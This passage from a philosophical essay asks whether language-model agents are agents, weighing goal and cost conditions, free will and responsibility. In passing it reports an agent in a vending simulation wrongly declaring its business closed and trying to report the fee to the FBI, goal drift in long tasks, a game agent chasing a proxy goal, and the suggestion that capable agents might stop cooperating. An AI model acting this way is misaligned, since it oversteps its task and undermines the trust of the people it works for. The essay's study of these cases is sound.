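6. Only systems that can respond to norms are agents, so it is not an agent.

If accuracy adds 100 to the score, for example, then such a system will give it up for 101 points' worth of user satisfaction.

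The first premise is too strict. A doctor who would break a patient's confidence to prevent a murder still takes confidentiality seriously. Sarma replies that a boundary that strong enough reasons can override is only a preference with a high weight. But Bratman's filter falls between an absolute boundary and a heavily weighted preference, because it keeps the agent from weighing most options that conflict with its plans, while the override lets the agent consider exceptional ones.

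Sarma adds to the second premise that the system must be able to stop without first reasoning that it should. If its reasoning is faulty, it can't rely on that reasoning to detect the fault, and a second reasoner added to check the first would have the same problem. The alarm should work more like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. Engineers already build something similar, a watchdog timer that restarts a computer when its software hangs. Sarma says that an agent's alarm must be part of the agent, not imposed from outside, but also that no outside observer could conclusively establish that a system has one. This makes the requirement hard to apply to both people and machines.

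The fourth premise is the weakest, because it treats the way a system was trained as a description of how it runs. The score is used in training, but ordinarily nothing calculates it when someone uses the finished model. The network calculates how probable each next token is, and a program picks one. Training strengthened whatever dispositions earned high scores, but these need not be dispositions to seek a high score. Lauro Langosco's game-playing program, for instance, ran past the coin it had been rewarded for reaching.

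Sarma makes the same point in defence of humans. Evolution favoured whatever increased reproduction, but the brain mechanisms it produced work by their own logic and don't maximise reproduction at every step. Sarma gives no good reason why this is true of brains but not of trained networks. Prompts that trick models into doing things they normally refuse are evidence that particular refusals are weak, but they don't show that training could never produce a firm one.

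### Rules that change with use

The self-adjusting robot differs from the others in that its past behaviour changes how it will process information later. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that every agent must have this feature. Leaving out random noise, they divide systems into three classes:

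```
Class I:    output = gain × input            (no memory)
Class II:   output = T(input)                (memory, but a fixed rule T)
Class III:  output = T_now(input)
            T_next = G(T_now, output)        (the rule itself changes)
```

They simulated one example of each class and gave it a regularly alternating input. The Class I example, a thermostatic switch, jumped between two fixed levels. The Class II example was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. Its response lagged but settled into the same pattern on every cycle. The Class III example was a memristor that also adjusted its own sensitivity, and its response kept drifting.

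Kagan and colleagues say that belonging to Class III is necessary for agency but not sufficient. Their third example, a memristor that adjusts its sensitivity, shows why, since it is no more an agent than a radio with automatic volume control. Still, the distinction helps separate fixed settings from limits that a system can change. A Tileworld robot with a fixed v would be in Class II, and one that adjusts v in response to its own record would be in Class III.

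However, the same robot can belong to either class, depending on how one describes it. If v counts as part of the robot's memory, then a single fixed rule determines both what the robot does and how v changes, which puts it in Class II. Kagan and colleagues reject the idea that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, because agency would then not be an objective feature of the system. Yet somebody has to decide what counts as memory and what counts as the rule. They list on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch on and off, under Class II.

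The same question arises for a language-model agent, because its output becomes part of its next input. If it writes a plan and then follows it, one can say either that its memory has changed or that it has changed its own rule.

### Do language-model agents keep their plans?

Language-model agents often start a long task by writing a to-do list, which stays in the text they read at each later step. The list does part of what Bratman thought plans do, since each item gives the agent a definite problem to solve. But many agents have no separate step that filters out options that conflict with the list. The model reads the list, the latest results and any new request together, and it rejects conflicting options only if it has learned to do so.

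In 2025 Rauno Arike and colleagues gave language-model agents a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives over a long simulated task. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to copy patterns from earlier text, which suggests that it did not result from the agents finding a better course of action.

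Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, also in 2025, had models run a simulated vending-machine business by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Some models usually made a profit, but all of them had runs that broke down, for example after misreading a delivery schedule. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded that the business had failed and declared it closed. When the $2 daily fee continued, it tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. It had reconsidered its plan because of a false belief, and it didn't return to the plan afterwards. Breakdowns weren't clearly linked to when the model's context window filled up, so running out of memory probably doesn't explain them.

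Agents have become much more reliable since then, so these results are weak evidence of how often current ones lose track of a plan. But reasoning models still make both of Rosie's mistakes. Some go back to reasoning after receiving a correct answer, as an overly cautious agent would. Others, *OckBench* found, persist with problems they rarely solve, which may be too bold, depending on what else they could have done with the tokens.

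Fleig-Goldstein thinks language models already have some limited commitments. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, GPT-3 often agreed, while GPT-4 kept to the right answer. Some image generators, asked for a room with no elephant, drew an elephant, apologised when the user complained and drew another. GPT-4's result is better evidence of commitment if the model also changes its answer when the user is right, since a model that never changed its answer would also have held to 6.

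The *OpenLife* agents came closer to limiting their own processing when the researchers let them decide how often to wake up. An agent that chose to sleep for an hour limited how much it would compute in that hour. Its choice would be better evidence that the limit was its own if it slept longer after several unproductive wakings and less after missing something important, as Bratman and colleagues' footnote suggests.

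Researchers could test whether a written plan works as an intention by offering an agent the same distractions before and after it writes the plan. If the plan works as a filter, the agent should spend fewer tokens considering minor distractions afterwards but still stop for major ones. Researchers could also secretly delete the plan halfway through the task. If the agent carried on exactly as before, the plan probably only described what it was going to do anyway.

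## Testing the two conditions on thermostats, bacteria and language-model agents

A language-model agent that used its plan to filter its options would go some way toward meeting the goal condition. The two-part proposal would also require it to bear the cost of its own computing. Nobody seems to have published a theory that requires exactly these two conditions, although several people hold one or the other.

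*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) comes closest to combining the two conditions. It holds that an agent will fall apart unless it acts, and that its goals must come from itself. This joins the goal condition to the most demanding sense of the cost condition, in which a system depends on its own activity. But that activity includes everything a system must do to stay in existence, and supplying the energy for its computing is at most a small part of it. Johannes Jaeger's *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* also defends a version of each condition. However, Jaeger aims to show that algorithms can't be agents, so he is unlikely to define an agent by how it runs them.

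Foster comes closer to requiring that an agent weigh the cost of its computation. Foster's agent constantly decides what to do and how much computation, money, risk and human attention to spend on making that decision, but its goal can come entirely from whoever it works for. Horibe and Suzuki apply the other condition, that the goal be the agent's own, since they exclude language models only because designers supplied the objective.

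Both conditions concern whether a system is an agent. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, separates this from whether a particular behaviour is an action. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an agent, but the tremor is not something they do. Machines would need the same distinction. If a language-model agent stops halfway through a sentence because the connection failed, stopping is not one of its actions.

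Wong also contrasts two ways of looking for agents. A field biologist watches what an unfamiliar creature does, while a physiologist studies how it works inside. Testing the two conditions requires something like the physiologist's approach, because you can't watch a chess program play and tell who pays for its electricity.

### Does one condition imply the other?

Barandiaran and Almendros think that a bacterium's goals follow from what it needs to keep existing. If this is true in general, the goal condition is redundant, because anything that depends on its own activity already has its own goals.

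A system's existence can be at stake while its main goal comes from somebody else, as with Masanao Toda's imaginary mining robot. The robot's need for fuel explains why it looks for fungus, but not why it digs for the ore its owners want.

People's goals also go beyond their needs. Yin and Wu (2026) point out in *Generative models of living development* that a person may accept hunger to keep a promise. Barandiaran and Almendros can explain this, because they think a person has to maintain not only a body but also a network of habits, which lasts only as long as the person keeps acting on them. On their view, a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right because being a philosopher is part of who she is, and she would lose that identity if she stopped caring about such things.

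But people sometimes try to change who they are. A smoker who wants to quit is trying to end one of her own habits. We could say she is protecting other habits, such as looking after her health, but then almost any goal would count as self-maintenance, and the theory would no longer explain why she wants to quit rather than keep smoking.

Something could also meet the goal condition even if its existence didn't depend on what it thought about. One of Homer's gods could decide to spend a century thinking only about revenge, but he would go on existing whatever he thought about. So in the sense of depending, neither condition implies the other.

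A system that takes account of its own computing time does need a goal, because it can't decide whether another minute is worthwhile without something to weigh that minute against. The goal can still be somebody else's, as it is for a program that manages its time well in a game its developers chose.

Yin and Wu offer a useful test of when a machine has something at stake. They require that a variable help to keep the system working, that it limit what the system does in several areas, that disturbing it leave the system vulnerable, and that the system's own history be able to change it. Calling the variable "energy" or "pain" isn't enough. The bank balance of Conway Research's Automaton plausibly meets the first three requirements, because the agent can't run without money and changes its behaviour as the balance falls. The fourth is doubtful, since designers fixed the rules that link the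 balance to behaviour. Yin and Wu add that a machine that met all four would have a concern only in a functional sense, and that whether it felt anything is a separate question.

### The seven cases

The table applies the goal condition and all three senses of the cost condition to the seven cases from the start.

| Case | Spends energy on computing? | Counts that cost? | Depends on its own activity to meet it? | Limits its own goals? |
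|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Only if it has a chip | No | No | No |
| *E. coli* | Yes, if its signalling is computing | No clear sign of it | Yes | Yes, in a simple way |
| Chess program | Yes | Often, when it manages its clock | No | No |
| Robot that recharges itself | Yes | Usually not | Yes, if someone supplies the power | No |
| Language-model agent | Yes | To some extent | Usually not | Partly |
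| Human being | Yes | Yes, roughly | Yes | Yes |

An experiment from the 1940s helps justify the entry for *E. coli* in the last column, which may seem generous. The French biologist Jacques Monod grew the bacteria on a mixture of glucose and lactose. They used up the glucose first and only then made the enzymes for lactose. This is a very simple way of putting one pursuit aside for another, and it serves the bacterium's own growth. The bacteria don't intend anything, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that beings incapable of intentional action can have genuine agency.

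The cost condition has two demanding senses. The chess program does better than the bacterium if bearing the cost means counting it, but worse if it means depending on one's own activity. Most people who find the cost condition attractive are probably thinking of the bacterium, which is a reason to prefer the second sense.

On that reading, the two conditions together sort the clear cases as most people would. The bacterium and the human being pass both. The rock, the thermostat and the chess program fail both, and the robot fails the goal condition. But the last column alone is enough to sort them this way. For these cases, the cost condition at best explains why the bacterium has goals of its own, and it excludes nothing that the goal condition would let in. It could make a difference only for the language-model agent, where it is unclear whether the goal condition is met.

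### A script and a firm

Conditions can be necessary for agency without being enough. Suppose an administrator writes a script that does housekeeping on a company's computers every night. It has sixty minutes, and it picks the tasks that matter most for the time they take:

```
task                  minutes   importance   per minute
back up files            30         90          3.0       run
send daily report         5         15          3.0       run
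rebuild search index     25         50          2.0       run
make small images        20         20          1.0       drop
```

The script also times its own planning and reuses the previous night's list if planning takes more than a second. The administrator gives processor time only to scripts that finish on schedule, so finishing on schedule helps the script get the time it needs. On a loose reading, the script therefore uses processor time, keeps track of it and depends on how much it uses, and it limits which goals its processing serves, but it is still not an agent.

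Foster distinguishes a limit from a budget. An ordinary process runs until it hits a limit and then fails, whereas an agent should plan around its budget and simplify its work as money or time runs low. The script already does a little of this, so the distinction doesn't exclude it. Foster would instead exclude it because a programmer wrote all its responses in advance.

A defender of the goal condition can object that the administrator chose the numbers in the importance column, so the script isn't limiting its *own* goals. Suppose, then, that the script learns by lowering the importance of any task whose results nobody opens, and after a year it has dropped several tasks that the administrator would have kept. It still doesn't seem to be an agent. The reason can't simply be that somebody else supplied the learning rule, because people's first motives come from outside them too.

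The script has only one way to pursue each task. If the backup fails because the disk is full, the script records an error. Somebody who wanted the files to be safe would look for another disk, delete unneeded files or phone a colleague. This is close to Bennett's point that goals explain an animal's behaviour because many different mechanisms all lead to food. So a third condition is needed, that the system can pursue its goals in different ways as circumstances change. Language-model agents meet this condition easily.

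A firm is a harder case because it seems to pass every test. It pays for the work that goes into its decisions, and it can decide that another month of market research isn't worth the money. If it keeps spending more than it earns, it goes bankrupt. It can also change its goals. Nokia began in 1865 as a wood-pulp mill and later made rubber boots, cables and telephones, and no founder set these later goals in advance.

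Some philosophers call a firm an agent. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, notes that economists routinely explain firms' behavior by treating them as choosing between options in pursuit of profit. He cites the philosopher Kendy Hess, who argues that corporations act from reasons and mechanisms of their own and so are not just puppets of outside forces. Chai and Railton add that a corporation can outlive all its members, own property that belongs to none of them, and stay politically neutral even when every member has firm political opinions.

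The obvious objection to counting firms as agents is that their employees do all the thinking. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) concludes that groups can meet the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues without being alive, but only thanks to their living members. This matters for the cost condition because a firm and its employees bear different costs. The firm pays wages for a long meeting, but the employees get tired, and if the firm goes bankrupt, they can look for other jobs. Those who think that only the employees act will conclude that the two conditions still let in too much, while those who accept that firms act have no reason to require that an agent be alive or do its thinking in one body.

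### Which part of the system would be the agent?

In 2026 language-model agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Suppose a shop asks one to move its billing records to a new database. The agent writes a plan, edits code and runs tests. The whole job doesn't fit in the model's context window, so the agent leaves notes for itself. The data centre may move the work between machines, and the agent may start other agents to handle parts of it.

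A language model's weights are a poor candidate for the agent because they are a file of numbers and, like any algorithm, do nothing until something runs them. The same weights may also be in use in two conversations at once, one to help a landlord write to a tenant about a dispute and the other to help the tenant reply. If the weights were the agent, a single agent would be acting for both sides.

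A single run of the model, from prompt to reply, at least does something, but it may last only seconds and leaves no trace in the model. Foster's definition excludes a model without memory for this reason. Barandiaran and Almendros compare such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to remember what he is doing. He can pursue one goal for the whole film only because he has these records, which suggests looking for an agent in the model together with its notes.

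The best candidate for what moves the billing records is therefore the model together with its notes, tools and the loop that runs it. This system keeps one goal all day, and what it did in the morning affects what it does in the afternoon. List holds a similar view about free will. He thinks that if a computer runs a program that makes free choices, the free will belongs to the whole system and not to the computer, just as it belongs to a person and not to the person's brain.

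It is unclear where this candidate begins and ends. If the provider switched to a newer model at noon and the new one carried on from the notes, the shop might never notice. It would also be unclear whether one agent or two had done the job. Chai and Railton raise the same difficulty for a driverless car, whose driver is a program that runs partly in the car and partly on distant computers. Foster notes that an agent may start others that outlast it, and that it may wait for hours without computing anything.

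The company that runs the model is certainly a better candidate for bearing the cost, but it doesn't know that the shop's records exist.

In present language-model systems, then, the conditions apply to different things. The company depends on its income to pay for the computing. The combination of model, notes and tools pursues the task. The dispositions most likely to count as the model's own goals, such as a reluctance to do tedious work, come from weights shared with thousands of other agents. A bacterium fills all three roles itself. An agent that paid for its own computer would combine two of them, but agents with wallets have so far earned very little.

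Another candidate includes the user. List quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argued in 2018 that a person and a machine act together, with the person starting and managing what the machine does. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a closer mixture, in which a model suggests the end of a sentence as someone writes it and the writer accepts the words as her own. These descriptions fit a writer with an assistant better than the shop, whose owner may have been asleep while the agent worked.

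### List's three requirements for free will

List's account of free will requires neither condition. He thinks that a system has free will if it meets three requirements:

1. It acts toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. It has more than one course of action open to it.
3. Its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

He uses Dennett's method as a source of evidence for agency, not to define it. He compares a good intentional explanation to a driving licence, which is a sign that someone can drive but is not the ability itself.

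List argues that a program can meet the second requirement, even though its exact state usually determines its next step, because an agent's options depend on a coarser description. Suppose an agent believes that a bug is in one of two files and wants to fix it. Many different patterns of activity in the chips fit that description, and some lead to opening the first file and others to opening the second. Both choices are therefore possible for the agent as described, even though each exact pattern allows only one. The same reasoning applies to anything that can be described at two levels, including the weather, so distinguishing choices from other events depends mostly on the first requirement.

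For the third, List applies two tests to a state such as an intention. The action would not have happened without it, and the same intention would have led to the same action in similar circumstances. When he raises his arm to vote "yes" in a committee, his intention to vote that way passes both tests. The exact state of his neurons does not, because a slightly different state would also have raised his arm. One could test a language-model agent in this way by changing its plan and seeing whether its actions change to match.

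List excludes thermostats and chess computers because we can explain them just as well without mentioning choice. This is convincing for thermostats. To explain a chess computer this way, he suggests a rule that gives the next state of the board for every possible state, but there are more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, so nobody could write the rule out. In practice we would have to say that the program picks the move with the highest score, which brings choice back in. List mentions this objection in a footnote but doesn't answer it. If the objection is right, either some chess programs pass his test or he needs another reason to exclude them.

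List doesn't claim that any existing system has free will, though he notes that Frank Martela has argued this for agents built on language models. He isn't troubled that many systems act only after a prompt, since a hibernating animal also does little but is still the kind of thing that makes choices when it wakes. He also imagines a drone that guards a coastline for months and decides for itself how to respond to unforeseen threats. Someone else chose its task and pays for its fuel, but on his account this doesn't count against it.

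### The case that language models are automata

Barandiaran and Almendros reach nearly the opposite conclusion by applying the three conditions for a minimal agent that Barandiaran helped to propose in 2009. A language model isn't an individual in the required sense, because people build and maintain it and nothing it writes helps to keep it in existence. Its norms aren't its own, because engineers chose the standard used to measure its errors in training. It partly meets the remaining condition, that an agent be the source of what it does. A bare model only reacts to its prompt, but everything it writes becomes part of its next input, so a model in a well-designed loop can change the conditions it responds to.

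They conclude that a language model is an automaton, a "library-that-talks". It carries out operations, which an observer can describe as steps toward an end, but it doesn't act. They do think its output has the structure of purposeful behaviour, because people wrote its training texts for reasons and some of that organisation survives in what the model writes. For example, a language model can put the steps of a cake recipe in the right order, although on their view it doesn't care whether anyone eats the cake.

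Part of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence is out of date. Their main example was GPT-3, from 2020, and they wrote that models never realise they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them. Reasoning models now often correct themselves in the middle of an answer, and coding agents run tests and fix what fails. Barandiaran and Almendros also worried that small errors would build up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and never checks its work will complete fifty steps without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time. Some agents can now finish a day's work, so they evidently catch many of their errors.

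This weakens the claim that models have no standards to work to, but it doesn't affect the main argument. An agent that fixes a failing test is working to a standard, but the shop or its programmers chose that standard. Barandiaran and Almendros left open how well such systems would perform, and said their conditions concern something more basic than performance. Their case therefore depends on whether goals must come from self-maintenance. If a disposition instilled by training can be a system's own, as a child's upbringing suggests, then the lack of a self-maintaining body doesn't settle the question.

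### Feedback control and partial agency

The American psychologist Michael Tomasello set a standard that is easier for machines to meet. In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), he proposed that agents differ from other things in how they organise their behaviour. An agent has a goal, perceives how its situation differs from that goal, acts to reduce the difference and checks the result. A thermostat does this in its simplest form, but Tomasello also requires flexible decisions about what to do. His account starts with lizard-like animals that pursue goals, then moves to mammals that can consider an action before taking it, apes that reason about why things happen, and humans who hold themselves to shared norms.

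By the standard of feedback control, a language-model agent that runs a test, identifies why it failed and tries something else looks more like a squirrel than a thermostat, and perhaps more like an agent than *E. coli* does. This standard doesn't require a system to supply the resources for its own computing or to have goals of its own, although the animals Tomasello describes do have their own goals.

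Verdicts this far apart suggest to some people that a yes or no is the wrong kind of answer. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, rates systems on eight dimensions that he collected from philosophy, biology, psychology and other fields. His example is a program that recommends videos and learns to keep people watching. A language-model agent of 2026 would have a different profile on the same dimensions:

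| Dimension | Video recommender, according to Crook | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starts things unprompted | Low to moderate | Moderate: takes many steps alone, but someone sets the task |
| Pursues goals | High | High, within the task |
| Reflects on its goals | Very low | Disputed: can write criticism of its own plan |
| Parts work together | High | Fairly high, though engineers build the model and tools separately |
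| Has a body | Very low | Very low |
| Adapts to context | Moderate to high | High |
| Learns from experience | Fairly high | Mostly through notes, since its weights stay fixed |
| Coordinates actions over time | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |

Crook treats self-maintenance as part of having a body, so something like the cost condition contributes to a system's profile. The goal condition hardly appears in that profile. The recommender gets a high rating for pursuing goals even though its developers chose its target, viewing time, and it can't change that target.

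Crook uses these profiles to explain a kind of harm. People recognise an agent by its body, its ability to start moving on its own and its persistence over time. The recommender has almost none of these features, so people don't treat it as something with aims that may conflict with theirs. A woman who means to be asleep by eleven is still watching videos at one, because the program performs better when she fails by her own standards. She would be more careful with a salesman. This explanation holds whether or not the recommender is really an agent, as long as it is good at getting what it aims at and she doesn't notice.

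Language-model agents probably create the opposite risk. They have no bodies, but they use language, and Barandiaran and Almendros think this leads people to imagine the rest of a conversation partner, much as they do when they imagine talking to an absent friend. People may therefore see more agency than there is, and trust an agent's promise to remember something when it won't.

### Responsibility and moral status

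A language-model agent could have free will in List's sense without being morally responsible for anything. List thinks moral responsibility requires both free will and the ability to think in moral terms. He argues that chimpanzees probably make free choices but largely lack this ability. AI systems with free will might eventually become candidates for responsibility, but they would need this ability too.

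Chai and Railton think that for now responsibility lies with whoever makes or uses the system. But they consider a case in which a driverless car that has passed every safety standard makes a decision that causes an accident, although the person in the car was paying proper attention. Neither the maker nor the person seems to be at fault. They suggest that in future it might make sense to hold the AI agent itself accountable, for example by restricting its resources or its freedom to act. They point out that courts already fine corporations and break them up without supposing that a corporation has feelings or a unified mind.

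The comparison with corporations is a good reply to anyone who thinks only a conscious being can be accountable. But a fine affects a corporation because the corporation will still exist next year and have less money. The agent that moved the shop's billing records may have stopped existing when the job finished, and a penalty imposed afterwards would fall on its provider or lead to changes in a model that thousands of other agents use. Chai and Railton recognise that the law would first need reliable ways to identify AI agents. It would also need agents that last long enough to lose something, which is one practical reason to care about the cost condition even if that condition isn't part of what makes something an agent.

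None of this settles whether such systems matter morally for their own sake. List treats consciousness as a separate question, since a system could in principle make choices without having feelings, or the reverse. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have experiences, though they admit that nobody understands consciousness well. They still suggest giving more capable agents some say in decisions that affect them, mainly for the practical reason that such agents may stop cooperating with people who allow them no purposes of their own.

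In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) reject the assumption, shared by nearly all these accounts, that agency belongs to an individual. They draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency emerges from social interactions and is inseparable from holding one another to account. Whether something has agency can therefore change with the observer and with the social or legal setting. This goes further than the claim that agency is relative to a frame, because the setting includes what people are entitled to demand of one another as well as how someone chooses to describe a system.

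Their view explains why one email can be an official promise when an authorised employee sends it and a mistake when an intern does. Foster accommodates this differently, by separating what an agent can do from what it has the authority to do. An agent may be able to delete a database but lack permission, which depends on its relationship with the person it works for. If Foster is right, authority is social, but the ability to pursue a goal need not be. For example, a castaway who builds a raft is acting even though nobody will ever ask her to justify it.

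Timaite and Castelle also warn that companies have an incentive to describe their models as agents, because this can shift blame from the company to an opaque network. That is a good reason to be suspicious when a company makes the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. A company can also remain responsible for what an agent does. In many countries an employer is liable for accidents that its drivers cause at work, even though the drivers are agents. A court could likewise accept that a language-model agent chose to delete the shop's records and still order its supplier to pay.
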